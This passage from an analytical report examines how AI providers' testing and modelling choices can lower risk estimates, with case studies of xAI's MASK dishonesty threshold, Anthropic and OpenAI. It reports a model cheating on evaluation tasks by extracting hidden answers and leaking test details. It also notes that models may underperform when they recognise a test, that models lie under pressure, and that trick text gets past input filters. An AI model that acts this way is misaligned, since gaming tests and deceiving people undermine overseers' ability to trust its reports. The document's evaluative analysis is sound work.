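Three of the five ways of combining the experts' answers give an estimate that passes the threshold. Each of the five can be defended, except perhaps dropping only the highest answer. The median protects against one careless expert, and the geometric mean suits answers that differ by multiples. The plain mean preserves the influence of the expert who said EUR 480 million, who may know something the others don't. Murray and colleagues gave every expert equal weight in their simulation, which also preserves the influence of high answers.

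The December study gives a reason for caution about weighting experts by their confidence. The team checked whether experts far from the group average also gave wider ranges, as they should if they took the disagreement into account. The correlation ranged from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another, with a mean of 0.38. Some experts' stated confidence was evidently only weakly related to how much their colleagues disagreed with them.

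A provider can also lower an estimate by averaging the experts' inputs before multiplying them. Suppose one expert expects 30 groups with a 5% success rate, and another expects 70 groups with a 15% success rate. Averaging each input first gives 50 groups and a 10% success rate, for a total of EUR 140 million. Calculating each expert's total and then averaging the two gives EUR 168 million, because the expert who expects more groups also expects them to succeed more often. Murray and colleagues preserved such links by drawing all the factors from one expert at a time. They did not model a similar link in reality, where better odds of success may attract more attackers.

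The provider then has to pick one number from the resulting distribution. Damage estimates are usually skewed, with most values fairly low and a few very high. For example, a lognormal distribution with a mean of EUR 140 million and a log standard deviation of 1 has a median of EUR 85 million, and its most likely value is only EUR 31 million. In the December study, the distribution from the human experts was so skewed that at least three-quarters of the simulated totals were lower than the mean.

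The provider's threshold refers only to "estimated damage", without specifying the mean or the median. The mean is the better choice for a limit on yearly damage. If each year's damage followed this distribution, the average over many years would approach EUR 140 million a year, and reporting the median would leave out much of the cost of the worst years. The median is useful extra information, but a provider that reports it alone makes its threshold considerably looser.

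A provider can also lower an average by leaving out rare disasters, and readers who see only the average can't tell. The ransomware model has 20 successful attacks a year, or 200 in ten years. Suppose 199 of them cost EUR 4 million each and one costs EUR 600 million. The mean is about EUR 7 million. If the provider removes the largest case as an outlier, the mean drops to EUR 4 million and the yearly estimate to EUR 80 million.

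Experts' ranges can have the same effect. For quantities, Murray and colleagues used a type of distribution whose mean is:

(lowest value + 4 × most likely value + highest value) ÷ 6

With a lowest value of EUR 2 million, a best guess of EUR 4 million and a highest value of EUR 24 million, the mean damage per attack is EUR 7 million. If the provider lowers only the highest value, to EUR 11 million, the mean falls to EUR 4.8 million and the yearly total to EUR 97 million. The best guess, which is probably what a reviewer will look at, doesn't change. In their method paper, Murray and colleagues say their approach probably underestimates the total where rare, extreme losses matter, and recommend modelling such losses separately.

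### Credit for safeguards

The EUR 140 million estimate is for attackers who can use everything the AI is capable of. A provider will want the estimate to reflect the filters, refusals and account bans that make this harder. The simplest way is to multiply it by a fifth factor, the probability that an attacker gets full access. If that probability is 70%, the estimate falls to EUR 98 million and passes.

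Murray and colleagues describe such a factor in their December study but left it out, which amounts to setting it at 100%. They reasoned that users could still get round the safeguards of even the most advanced models, so determined attackers could reach most capabilities. They added that the factor would matter more as safeguards improve. Collman, Rogero and Brewer are more pessimistic in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, which reviews company frameworks mostly from early 2025. They argue that protections tend to fail within days or even minutes of a model's release, and see no principled reason to expect this to change.

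Giving no credit at all would be unfair to a provider with strong safeguards, and would take away one reason to build them. But the size of the credit is easy to overstate, because a test of a safeguard measures something different from the factor in the risk model. Suppose a filter blocks 90% of harmful requests. An attacker who can make 20 independent attempts has an 88% chance of getting at least one through:

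1 − 0.9^20 = 0.88

If an attacker needs only one successful request, the right factor is 88%, and a provider that uses 10% has mistaken the success rate per request for the rate per attacker. Bans could limit the number of attempts, but only if attackers can't easily open new accounts.

Safeguards also stop some attackers more easily than others, and the groups they block are probably the least skilled. If they block 15 of the 50 groups, taking 30% off the damage would therefore probably lower the estimate too much. If those 15 groups would have caused only 10% of the damage, the estimate falls to EUR 126 million, well above the threshold.

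Assuming that safeguards work independently can lower an estimate. If three safeguards each stop 15% of attacks and work independently, 61% of attacks get past all three, and the estimate is EUR 86 million. If the attacks that get past one safeguard also get past the other two, 85% get through, and the estimate is EUR 119 million. A provider can only justify the lower figure by having people test the combined system while trying to get past every layer.

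A provider can also count the effect of its safeguards twice. If it measured the 10% success rate on the release version with filters switched on, the rate already includes their effect, and multiplying by 70% would count it again. Assumptions about defenders can lower the estimate too. Murray and colleagues left out improvements in companies' defences because they expected attackers to adopt AI faster. A provider could instead assume that defenders will adopt it faster, lower the success rate from 10% to 7%, and reach EUR 98 million without mentioning its own safeguards.

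### Whether to use numbers or words

An estimate can be changed in so many ways that it may seem wiser not to publish one. If a provider sets a threshold at EUR 100 million and reports EUR 98 million, its decision depends on the exact figure. Murray and colleagues advise against using their own exact figures for this kind of decision, partly because their language-model estimators are still experimental.

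Assumptions can also lower an estimate that is given in words instead of numbers. A team that rates the risk "moderate" has made assumptions about how many groups will attack and how well the safeguards hold, but it may never have written them down. It can also change the rating from "high" to "moderate" without changing any inputs. Koessler and colleagues found that verbal risk thresholds are very uncommon in regulation, which suggests that regulators in other industries have reached a similar view.

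Murray and colleagues argue for publishing numbers mainly because numbers let experts see exactly where they disagree. In their malware trial, one group gave a figure of 33% and the other gave 55% to 60%. If both had only called the risk "increased", they might have thought they agreed. The arguments each group made in the workshop discussion showed that they disagreed about what can be inferred about real attacks from a hacking puzzle, which is a question researchers can study.

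Collman and colleagues make the same point about AI companies. They expect people to dispute any figures the companies publish, and call this "the whole point". They also suspect that companies deliberately leave numbers out of their frameworks, because an honest total might put off investors and alarm policymakers. They infer this from the companies' incentives and offer no evidence from inside them. The Code has since made risk estimates compulsory for its signatories, though it still accepts estimates given in words instead of numbers.

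Numerical estimates also make it possible to find out that a model was wrong. In their method paper, Murray and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts a tenfold rise in damage. If no such rise happens, someone should review the model. This check only catches large errors. According to the Sophos surveys the paper cites, the average ransom payment halved between 2024 and 2025. With swings that large, nobody could tell from later damage whether the ransomware provider should have reported EUR 98 million or EUR 140 million.

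A numerical estimate is therefore useful mainly when the provider publishes the inputs along with the total. "EUR 85 million" on its own is hardly more informative than "moderate". If the provider also reports 45 groups, 3.5 attempts, 9% and EUR 6 million, a reader who thinks 50 groups and 10% are more realistic can substitute those values and get EUR 105 million, which is over the threshold.

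## How can the effort put into testing a model lower an estimate?

A provider can lower its risk estimate by testing its model less thoroughly than a determined attacker would, because the estimate depends partly on test results. Readers can replace a published input they doubt, but a test result is harder to correct. If the provider reports that its model failed a hacking task, readers can't tell whether the model would have passed with more computing time, better tools or a second try unless someone outside the company repeats the test.

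### How test results enter the estimate

In the ransomware example, the tests determine whether the model meets the tier's capability condition. If they don't show that it does, the model stays out of the tier regardless of its damage estimate.

Tests also affect the estimated success rate if experts base it on the hardest task the model can solve, as they did in SaferAI's study. Suppose the ransomware provider's experts expect 10% of attacks to succeed if the model can solve a four-hour task, and 7% if it can only solve one-hour tasks. If the model fails the four-hour task in testing, the risk estimate drops from EUR 140 million to EUR 98 million, even though the assumptions about the criminals and their victims haven't changed.

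A failed test is much weaker evidence than a passed one. A model that breaks into a system without seeing the answers in advance has shown that it can do so. A model that fails may lack the ability, or it may have run out of time, hit a software fault or needed a tool that it didn't have. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, treat the most dangerous capability that any test has detected as a lower bound on what the model can do. If the tests are equally sensitive at every level of danger, their formula for the chance of noticing that a model is over a threshold becomes:

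P(detection) = 1 − e^(−r × d)

Here r is the sensitivity of the tests and d is how far the model's true capability lies above the threshold. With a sensitivity of 1, the tests detect a model 3 units above the threshold 95% of the time, but a model half a unit above it only 39% of the time. If the provider halves the sensitivity, that 39% falls to 22%. The formula can't give a real detection rate, because the units are arbitrary and it assumes that tests never raise a false alarm. But it does show that weak tests are most likely to miss models just above the threshold.

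A model may also do worse than it could because it recognises that it is in a test.

### Computing budget

Testers usually cap how many tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) a model may use on a task. If the model reaches the cap, the run ends and counts as a failure. The best recent evidence on the capabilities that tests miss because of these caps comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models.

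In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026), AISI and the security company Irregular tested models released up to November 2025 on private hacking tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt. The models solved about 8% of its tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million, and each doubling of the budget added roughly the same amount to the success rate. AISI illustrates this with a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. If that model's score rises evenly with each doubling, it reaches 17.5% at 10 million tokens and passes 20% at about 14 million. A provider with a 20% threshold could stop at 10 million, a round number that few people would question, and report that its model was below the threshold.

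Results outside cybersecurity are more mixed. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models far larger inference budgets than usual on five non-cybersecurity benchmarks. They ran each task five times with feedback on whether an answer was correct and five times without it.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget | Average gain |
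|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

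The gains on the first two varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath figure is based on only twelve tasks. The usual budgets in software were already large, so the small gains there don't mean that budgets are unimportant. On AISI's hacking tasks, which McFadyen and colleagues also analysed, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens, so their scores at that point are minimums.

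The token budget used in testing can change which tier a model falls into. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates the longest hacking task a model can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled human. For frontier models, the estimate rises from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours with 50 million. If a tier began at eight hours with 80% reliability, the same model would reach it only with the larger budget.

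Newer models also gain more from extra tokens than older ones do, so a provider that tests each new model with the same token budget will miss more capability each time. The provider could reasonably say that it kept the budget fixed to make its models comparable. AISI caps one set of tasks at 2.5 million tokens, partly for comparability, and acknowledges that the cap understates what models can do. A fixed cap is suitable for tracking progress over time, but a provider deciding whether its model is dangerous needs to know what the model can do with a realistic budget.

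Extra tokens don't always help. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), Seah, Zheng and colleagues describe a joint exercise by several national AI institutes and the European Commission. In its cyber tests of two openly released models, doubling the budget from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens brought almost no extra successes. One model reached the limit on about 81% of its failed tasks in Cybench, the set of hacking puzzles that SaferAI used, but mostly because it kept repeating itself. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) reports that success on Cybench rises with spending, but that on a benchmark for defenders the best model used about a tenth as many tokens as some weaker ones. So a provider that tests with a small token budget isn't necessarily hiding anything, but it should be able to show that a larger one made no difference.

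### Number of attempts

A model that succeeds in 5% of attempts looks harmless if the provider lets it try once. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success grows quickly:

Ten attempts: 1 − 0.95^10 = 0.40, or 40%

Fifty attempts: 1 − 0.95^50 = 0.92, or 92%

Suppose the ransomware provider used these test results directly as its success rate. A rate of 5% would give an estimate of EUR 70 million a year. If the provider assumed that the criminals get ten tries per attack, the rate would be 40% and the estimate EUR 560 million. The provider has to decide whether an "attempt" means one run of the model or a whole campaign against one company, and a reader may not notice which meaning it chose.

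Real attempts aren't independent, however. A 5% average could mean that the model solves the same five tasks out of a hundred every time and never solves the rest, and then fifty attempts would still give 5%. Most results lie between that and full independence. In the joint exercise, Seah and colleagues ran 79 beginner-level tasks ten times each. One model solved 49% of the tasks in some attempts but not in others, and the other model did so for 57%, so a single attempt at any of those tasks could have succeeded or failed.

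Some targets also react to failed attacks. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between targets that an attacker can reset and targets that remember earlier attempts. Someone who has a copy of a program can attack it thousands of times in private, whereas a login page may lock the account after a few failures, and an alert company will block the attacker's address. The 92% figure might apply to the copy but hardly to the login page, although attackers can still practise on the copy first.

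Too few attempts can also make a capability look absent. A model with a true success rate of 5% will fail ten independent attempts in a row 60% of the time, and a tester would need 59 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing it succeed at least once. Even a model with a success rate of 26% will fail all ten about 5% of the time, so a provider that reports "no successes in ten attempts" has ruled out only rates above about 26%, at 95% confidence.

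The provider can also weaken a test by splitting a fixed token budget into many short runs. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten runs that shared the same total budget. On FrontierMath, three of the newest models did worse with ten runs, even at the largest budget. On SWE-Bench Pro, ten runs did better only when the total was at least 23 million tokens, because with less, each run ended before the model had got far. On Humanity's Last Exam, however, ten runs raised the average score from 42% to 61%. Depending on the benchmark and budget, ten attempts per task may therefore give a lower score than one long attempt, even though they sound more thorough.

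### Tools, training and refusals

A model needs software around it, which testers call a scaffold, to run commands, keep notes and decide what to do next. An attacker can improve the scaffold and can sometimes retrain the model. Wei and colleagues tried this with an open model, Qwen2.5-Coder with 32 billion parameters, on hacking tasks from a competition for high-school students. They used repeated attempts, longer runs, automatic rewriting of prompts, automatic changes to the workflow, and training on the model's own successful solutions. With 8 hours of computing on a single data-centre chip and no outside help, they raised the success rate by more than 40% relative to the starting point.

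A provider of a closed model could argue that criminals can't retrain it, so a test with retraining would overstate the risk. That argument is fair if the provider offers no retraining service and protects the weights well. It doesn't justify testing with a poor scaffold, because anyone with access to the model can improve the scaffold.

Seah and colleagues found no significant effect from changing the prompts or removing a single tool, because the models usually worked around the missing tool. That sometimes took many times more tokens, so removing a tool could lower scores more in a test with a tight token budget. The randomness setting had a large effect on one of the two models, whose average score was about 39% lower at the highest setting than at the lowest. A provider could test a model badly without intending to, by leaving such a setting at its default.

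Even including a function that lets the model give up can affect the result. The other model in the exercise abandoned around 40% of its failed runs, often by calling such a function, which the testers had provided. Wei and colleagues had removed the same kind of function from their scaffold to encourage the model to keep trying for longer.

Software faults can lower scores too. Seah and colleagues searched the records of failed runs for keywords that suggest trouble in the test environment, such as missing files or services that didn't respond. These appeared in 13% of one model's failures and 40% of the other's. In one task, four of the ten attempts failed because the instructions called a file "encrypt.txt" when its real name was "encrypt.py". A keyword search will flag some harmless errors, and the models could still have solved the affected tasks in other ways, so faults probably explain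 less than 40% of the second model's failures. Finding out how many they do explain requires someone to read the records, and a team that is satisfied with a low score has little reason to do that.

Refusals can also lower the estimate. Suppose the model refuses 30% of the hacking tasks and solves 10% of the others. If the provider counts refusals as failures, the success rate is 7% and the ransomware estimate falls to EUR 98 million. An attacker who gets past the refusals would have a success rate closer to 10%.

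### Scoring rules

After the runs, the provider has to decide what counts as a success. In June, METR (2026) published an unusually clear example of how much this decision can matter. It had tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks to find its time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes 50% of the time.

The model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another it put code into its intermediate submissions that revealed details of the hidden tests. METR calculated the result in three ways:

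| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | None reported |

The highest figure is more than 20 times the lowest, and the only difference is the scoring rule. If a tier began at 40 hours, the model would reach it under the second and third rules but not the first. METR considers none of the three figures robust. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several long tasks, and 270 hours is far beyond what METR's tasks can reliably measure. METR concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its competitors.

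A provider that published only the 11.3 hours could truthfully say it had followed METR's standard method. That method makes sense for measuring how well a model writes software, since a model that steals the answer hasn't done the work. It is less obviously suited to estimating cyber risk, because finding and exploiting a weakness in a computer system is the skill the test should detect.

Less drastic scoring rules can also change a result. One of AISI's tests, a simulated network attack called The Last Ones, has 32 steps. A model that completes 31 of them scores 97% if the tester counts completed steps and zero if the tester counts only finished attacks. If a model can submit several answers, the provider can count the best, the first or the last. McFadyen and colleagues found that counting only the first or last answer lowered the solve rate on most of their benchmarks.

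### What the Code requires

The Code calls bringing out a model's full abilities "elicitation". Appendix 3.2 requires elicitation to be at least state of the art, which the glossary defines as going beyond best practice. The provider must minimise the risk of under-elicitation, where tests show less capability than users could obtain. The appendix suggests adapting the computing budget, scaffold and tools, fine-tuning the model (training it further), and improving the prompts.

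Providers' tests must match how they expect customers to use the model, as well as the attackers in their scenarios. If a company plans to sell its model inside a coding product with a powerful scaffold, it may not test the model with a much simpler scaffold. It must also consider how customers already use similar models, if it knows this and can't rule out that its own model will be used the same way.

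Appendix 3.4 requires test teams to have enough computing power for long runs, parallel runs and repeats. They also need engineers who can inspect the results and fix software bugs or refusals that "might lead to artificially lowered capability estimates". Where appropriate, the teams must have access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. The Code gives 20 business days for testing only as an example.

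These rules cover nearly every choice described above, so a provider that tested once, with a tight budget and a broken environment, would be in clear breach. But words such as "adequate" and "appropriate" leave the amounts open. Twenty days of testing may include fifty long runs per task or two short ones, and the Code doesn't specify how many runs a provider needs.

### How much testing is enough?

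One way to decide is to keep raising the budget until the score stops rising. McFadyen and colleagues measure the growth that remains at the end of a test like this:

remaining growth = (score at full budget − score at half budget) ÷ log10(2)

Growth in the score is measured in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens, and it counts as weak if it is below 1. If the score rises from 40% to 42% when the budget doubles, growth is 6.6 points, so the test ended too early. The standard is strict, because in a test with 71 tasks and five runs of each, the last doubling can add at most one successful run. AISI is developing a related idea, the "minimum informative budget", by checking whether extra computing still lets a model solve harder tasks.

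A flat curve shows only that more tokens don't help with the current setup. A better scaffold might make it rise again. The provider could also set the budget at the point where the curve flattened for an earlier model, as Seah and colleagues suggest. But newer models tend to make use of larger budgets, so the old limit may be too low for them.

Comparing a test's token limit with the length of its tasks can show, before the test begins, whether the limit is too low. AISI's preliminary figures suggest that a model needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour-long task and billions for a week's work. The second cyber tier in METR's example framework involves challenges that would take an expert 40 hours, or a working week. A provider that capped its tests at 2.5 million tokens would probably never see its model reach that tier, however capable the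 model was.

Irregular proposes looking at the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. This tends to fall as the budget grows, then rise once the extra tokens go mainly into runs that fail anyway. The budget where it is lowest is a sensible choice for an attacker who wants value for money. But a state or a rich criminal group may pay more for one important target, so a provider whose scenarios include such attackers should test with larger budgets.

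Cost is a weak reason for small budgets in this kind of test. At its limit of 50 million tokens, AISI paid about $10 per run on average and less than $60 for the most expensive run. At the average price, five runs of each of 71 tasks would cost about $3,600. The Code's glossary describes the outside attackers that providers must secure their models against as teams of about ten experienced professionals who can spend several months and up to EUR 1 million on one operation. A provider that spends only a tiny fraction of that sum on testing can hardly claim to match these attackers. Cost is a stronger reason for limiting long simulated attacks and studies with human participants, which are far more expensive.

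### Can testing be too thorough?

A provider could object that unlimited elicitation measures what a model can do when its own developers run it with perfect tools and endless retries. Few criminals have those advantages. Test environments are also tidier than real networks. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) notes that benchmarks often resemble the tasks on which developers train their models, which can make scores too high. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* calls for cyber tests with active defenders instead of passive targets. A model that needs 50 million tokens of noisy trial and error might never finish an attack on a company with a competent security team.

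Feedback is another source of exaggeration. On Humanity's Last Exam, McFadyen and colleagues found that repeated answers added 25 points when the testers told the model whether each answer was correct, but only 9 points when they didn't. An attacker gets no such feedback on an open question in biology. Feedback is more realistic in hacking, because an attacker who gets into a system can usually see that the attack worked.

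These objections are sound, but they concern the step from capability to harm, which the risk model already includes. Suppose a provider measures a success rate of 30% with a large testing budget, then argues that defenders would stop two-thirds of those attacks and reports 10%. A reader who thinks defenders would stop only half can work out 15% instead. If the provider had allowed for defenders by testing with a small budget, it might also have arrived at 10%, but the reader could not see how much it had deducted or why.

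## Have AI developers reported results just below their own thresholds?

There is little evidence that any developer has lowered a risk estimate to pass a threshold. The fullest public record is for xAI, which develops the Grok models. For about ten months, it had a numerical threshold that anyone could compare with its published scores. One model scored one point below the threshold. xAI released two others even though they scored well above it.

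### xAI's threshold for lying

xAI (2025) published its Risk Management Framework on 20 August. To deploy a system, the company required "a dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2 on MASK". It treated this as a threshold for loss of control, on the reasoning that a tendency to deceive makes such a loss more likely.

MASK is a public benchmark that tests whether a model will say something it doesn't believe. Testers first ask a question in a situation that gives the model a reason to lie. For example, they might tell the model to act as press officer for a company with a faulty product, then ask about the fault. They separately ask about the same fact in a neutral setting to find out what the model believes, and compare the answers. In xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), the company calculates the result from 1,000 questions:

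dishonesty rate = questions where the model holds a consistent belief and explicitly contradicts it ÷ all questions

Evasive answers don't count as lies, and neither do false answers that the model believes. If the model answers a question inconsistently in the neutral setting, testers can't establish what it believes, so its answer to that question doesn't count as a lie either.

The threshold was generous. Grok 4, xAI's main model at the time, had a dishonesty rate of 43%. xAI dated Grok 4's model card the same day as the framework, so it presumably knew that score when it chose the threshold. The scores since then are:

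| Model card | Model | Dishonesty rate | Threshold of under 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Grok 4 | 43% | Met |
| August 2025 | Grok Code Fast 1 | 71.9% | Exceeded |
| September 2025 | Grok 4 Fast, with reasoning | 47% | Met |
| September 2025 | Grok 4 Fast, without reasoning | 63% | Exceeded |
| November 2025 | Grok 4.1, with reasoning | 49% | Met |
| November 2025 | Grok 4.1, without reasoning | 46% | Met |
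| April 2026 | Grok 4.20 | 27% (modified test) | Met |
| July 2026 | Grok 4.5 | 0.67% (new grading) | No longer in the framework |
| August 2026 | Grok 4.6 | 1.90% (new grading) | No longer in the framework |

### Two models above the threshold

xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) is dated six days after the framework. In it, xAI wrote that the 71.9% did not pose serious concerns, because it had built the model for agentic coding (writing and running code with little supervision) and didn't expect people to use it widely as a general assistant. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article for the watchdog group the Midas Project, describes this as a claim that the threshold didn't apply to a coding model. xAI didn't quite claim that. It never mentioned the threshold.

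The explanation also seems inconsistent with the rest of the card, where xAI wrote that it had run most of its usual tests because people could use the model for general chat. Gallagher adds that loss of control is arguably a bigger risk with coding agents than with chatbots. xAI could reply that MASK's questions resemble chat more than programming, so a high score may be weak evidence of how the model behaves when it edits a file.

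*xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, points out that the framework had no exemption for coding models. The framework did have a broader escape clause, in which xAI considered it conceivable that the benefits of a particular type of release could outweigh the risks a benchmark had identified. Its example was a model with dangerous cyber skills released only to trusted defenders. xAI didn't invoke the clause for Grok Code Fast 1, which was available much more widely, to xAI's business customers and through other companies' products.

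xAI wrote in its announcement that it had quietly released the model the week before under the codename "sonic" and had since replaced it with new versions several times. The first release may therefore have come within days of the framework.

The second case has attracted less attention. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), dated 19 September, reports 47% for the model with reasoning, where it works through a problem before answering, and 63% without. Customers could use either mode. xAI again didn't mention the threshold, and concluded that the model presented a low risk.

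xAI published both scores, and anyone with the framework could see that they were above the threshold, so neither case is an example of a shaped estimate. xAI discounted Grok Code Fast 1's result because of the model's purpose, though its rule didn't distinguish between models by purpose. A provider that narrows a threshold's scope after seeing the result doesn't need to lower the estimate.

### Did xAI shape the 49%?

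A company that kept adjusting its model or its test until it passed would likely end up with a score like 49%. But xAI had an easier way to pass. In September it tested Grok 4 Fast with a short instruction to be truthful and not mislead the user, which it added to the system prompt (the standing text that a model receives before each conversation). The dishonesty rate fell from 47% to 21% with reasoning and from 63% to 54% without it. A similar instruction would probably have brought Grok 4.1's score far below the threshold.

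An instruction like this is a legitimate mitigation if every user's version of the model has it, but a way of gaming the test if only the tested version does. For Grok 4 Fast, xAI rightly used the scores without the instruction as its main results, because the version it sold didn't have it. But the card is inconsistent, because xAI also wrote that it had implemented the mitigation in Grok 4 Fast. The framework had also described system prompts that told xAI's models not to deceive.

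Chance is a plausible explanation for the 49%. Suppose xAI's scores were equally likely to fall anywhere between 25% and 75%. A single score would then land within two points below the threshold 4% of the time. xAI published seven scores while the threshold was in force, counting Grok 4's, so the chance of at least one landing there is:

1 − (1 − 0.04)^7 = 0.25, or 25%

The calculation is rough, partly because two modes of the same model won't have independent scores. But a result that would occur by chance a quarter of the time is weak evidence. Statistical tests for bunching need many more results than one company has published.

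Legitimate mitigation may also partly explain the result. xAI wrote that it had trained Grok 4.1 to be honest and that this had reduced its lying. However, xAI gave no score from before the training, and in both modes the model still lied more often than Grok 4. The scores of intermediate versions would show whether xAI stopped this training as soon as the model passed, but the card doesn't include them.

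The 49% score gives little assurance, whatever its cause. If the 1,000 questions are a random sample of the situations in which a model might lie, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 46% to 52%, which includes the 50% limit. A 20% safety margin, as in the ransomware example, would have lowered the working limit to 40%, and every score xAI published in 2025 would have exceeded it. The LessWrong post calls xAI's thresholds "near-meaningless" because meeting them is hardly evidence of safety. That seems right for MASK, since a model that lies 49% of the time under pressure is about as trustworthy as one that lies 51% of the time.

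xAI had a second numerical threshold, which shows better how test conditions can decide a result. The framework required its systems to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. In the Grok 4.1 card, xAI reported that its input filter, which is meant to block such questions, missed 3% of those in biology and none in chemistry. When testers added text intended to trick the filter, it missed 20% and 12%. The filter alone would keep the system within the threshold in the first test but not in the second, and the framework didn't specify which one counted. The model itself may also refuse questions that the filter misses, so these figures don't prove a breach.

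The same card contains a clear case of honest error. xAI disclosed that its earlier cards had measured refusals of harmful requests using only the English prompts in a multilingual test set. It had reported that Grok 4 Fast answered 0% of these requests. Grok 4.1, tested in all the languages, answered 5% to 7%. The models differ, so the error may not account for the whole gap, but it probably made the earlier models look safer. xAI found and reported the mistake, which a company intent on low figures would have had little reason to do.

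### How the threshold disappeared

xAI (2025) kept the MASK threshold when it updated its framework on 30 December, but it then changed the test. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), published in April, reports a dishonesty rate of 27% on "a modified version" of MASK, without describing the modification. For comparison, xAI gives 43% for Grok 4, the same figure it reported in 2025. Either the modification made no difference to Grok 4's score, or xAI compared results from two different tests.

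xAI (2026) then replaced the framework with one that took effect on 30 June and uses much of the Code's vocabulary. It mentions acceptance criteria, risk tiers and safety margins, but has no MASK threshold and no other figure that a model must stay below. Grok 4.5 followed eight days later, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). In SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (SpaceXAI is a trading name of xAI), the dishonesty rate is 0.67%, which the company now tracks "as a release indicator rather than a pass/fail result".

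This score comes from a version called MASK-Rectified, which doesn't count a false answer as a lie if the model is obviously playing a role and knows it. A good argument for this change is that a model that has agreed to play a press officer may be acting rather than deceiving. But pressure to lie often comes with a role, so the new grading could also excuse some of the behaviour that MASK is supposed to measure. The scoring rule may affect the result more than the model does, as with METR's three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol. SpaceXAI didn't give a score under the original grading, so readers can't tell how much of the fall from 27% to under 1% comes from a more honest model.

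The rate rose to 1.90% for Grok 4.6. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) also has a changelog, which records a correction to the MASK results made five days after the card's original date. Dating the correction is good practice, but the entry would be more useful if it included the old figure.

Dropping the MASK threshold is defensible, given how little it measured, but its replacement is harder to check. The company wrote in the Grok 4.6 card that the model scored below the June framework's safety thresholds for dangerous biological and chemical knowledge, but the framework's public version doesn't state those thresholds. Grok 4.6 answered 67.4% of questions correctly on a test of practical virology, up from 65.5% for Grok 4.5, and an outsider can't tell whether the threshold is 68% or 95%. The AI Office may have received a fuller version of the framework.

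### Anthropic's judgement on Mythos 5

Some threshold decisions depend more on judgement than on a single score. In its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026), Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5, without its safeguards, could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". It also judged that the model had not crossed CB-2, its own policy's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons.

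Both conclusions can be true, because a model can provide significant uplift without helping to create a novel weapon. For example, a state laboratory might work much faster with a model that finds the right papers and explains why an experiment failed, yet still produce only weapons that already exist. The judgement depends on what Anthropic considers novel and how much the model has to contribute before its help counts. Two competent teams with the same test results could disagree about either.

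Outsiders can compare dated public versions of Anthropic's policy to see whether the company changed its definition of CB-2 after testing began. They can also search public documents for an advance statement of which results would mean the model had crossed the threshold. Without one, the company could describe almost any result as falling short. To check the judgement itself, outsiders would need access to the model without its safeguards, details of the test conditions, and each expert's view, including any dissent. Some of that material would be dangerous to publish, so a government body or specialists with security clearance would have to do this check.

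A company that wanted to hide a near miss probably wouldn't have written that its model gives significant uplift. Gallagher also reports that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its core commitment to pause development if it couldn't meet its safety thresholds, so it may have had less reason to stay below the threshold in June. The case looks more like an honest judgement call than gaming, but the disclosure doesn't rule out motivated modelling, and the two conclusions alone aren't enough to settle the question.

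### Thresholds declared as a precaution

OpenAI has several times placed its models in a stricter risk category, although the incentives would predict the opposite. In 2025 and 2026 it treated models as "High" under its Preparedness Framework as a precaution, while it was still uncertain whether they belonged there. One of these was GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model from February 2026 and the first that OpenAI treated as "High" for cybersecurity. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI placed GPT-6 Astra at "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first of its models to reach that level.

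The decision on GPT-5.3-Codex is more informative than the one on Astra. A company that always resolved doubt in its own favour would have put GPT-5.3-Codex in the lower category, and few outsiders could have proved it wrong. The evidence on Astra may have been too strong to dispute, in which case its designation is weak evidence of how OpenAI handles borderline results. A "Critical" label also shows customers that a model is powerful, although it has drawbacks for the company too. Axios reported in September that OpenAI would give Astra's full cyber capabilities only to a small group of testers.

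Even when a developer classifies a model cautiously, it may not apply all the safeguards that the classification calls for. According to Gallagher, the "High" classification of GPT-5.3-Codex should also have triggered safeguards against misalignment, where a model pursues goals its developers didn't intend. OpenAI acknowledged in its safety report that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and argued that these safeguards were only for models that could also act autonomously over long periods. It said it had no robust way to evaluate that ability. Outside critics Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler concluded that the wording was not ambiguous.

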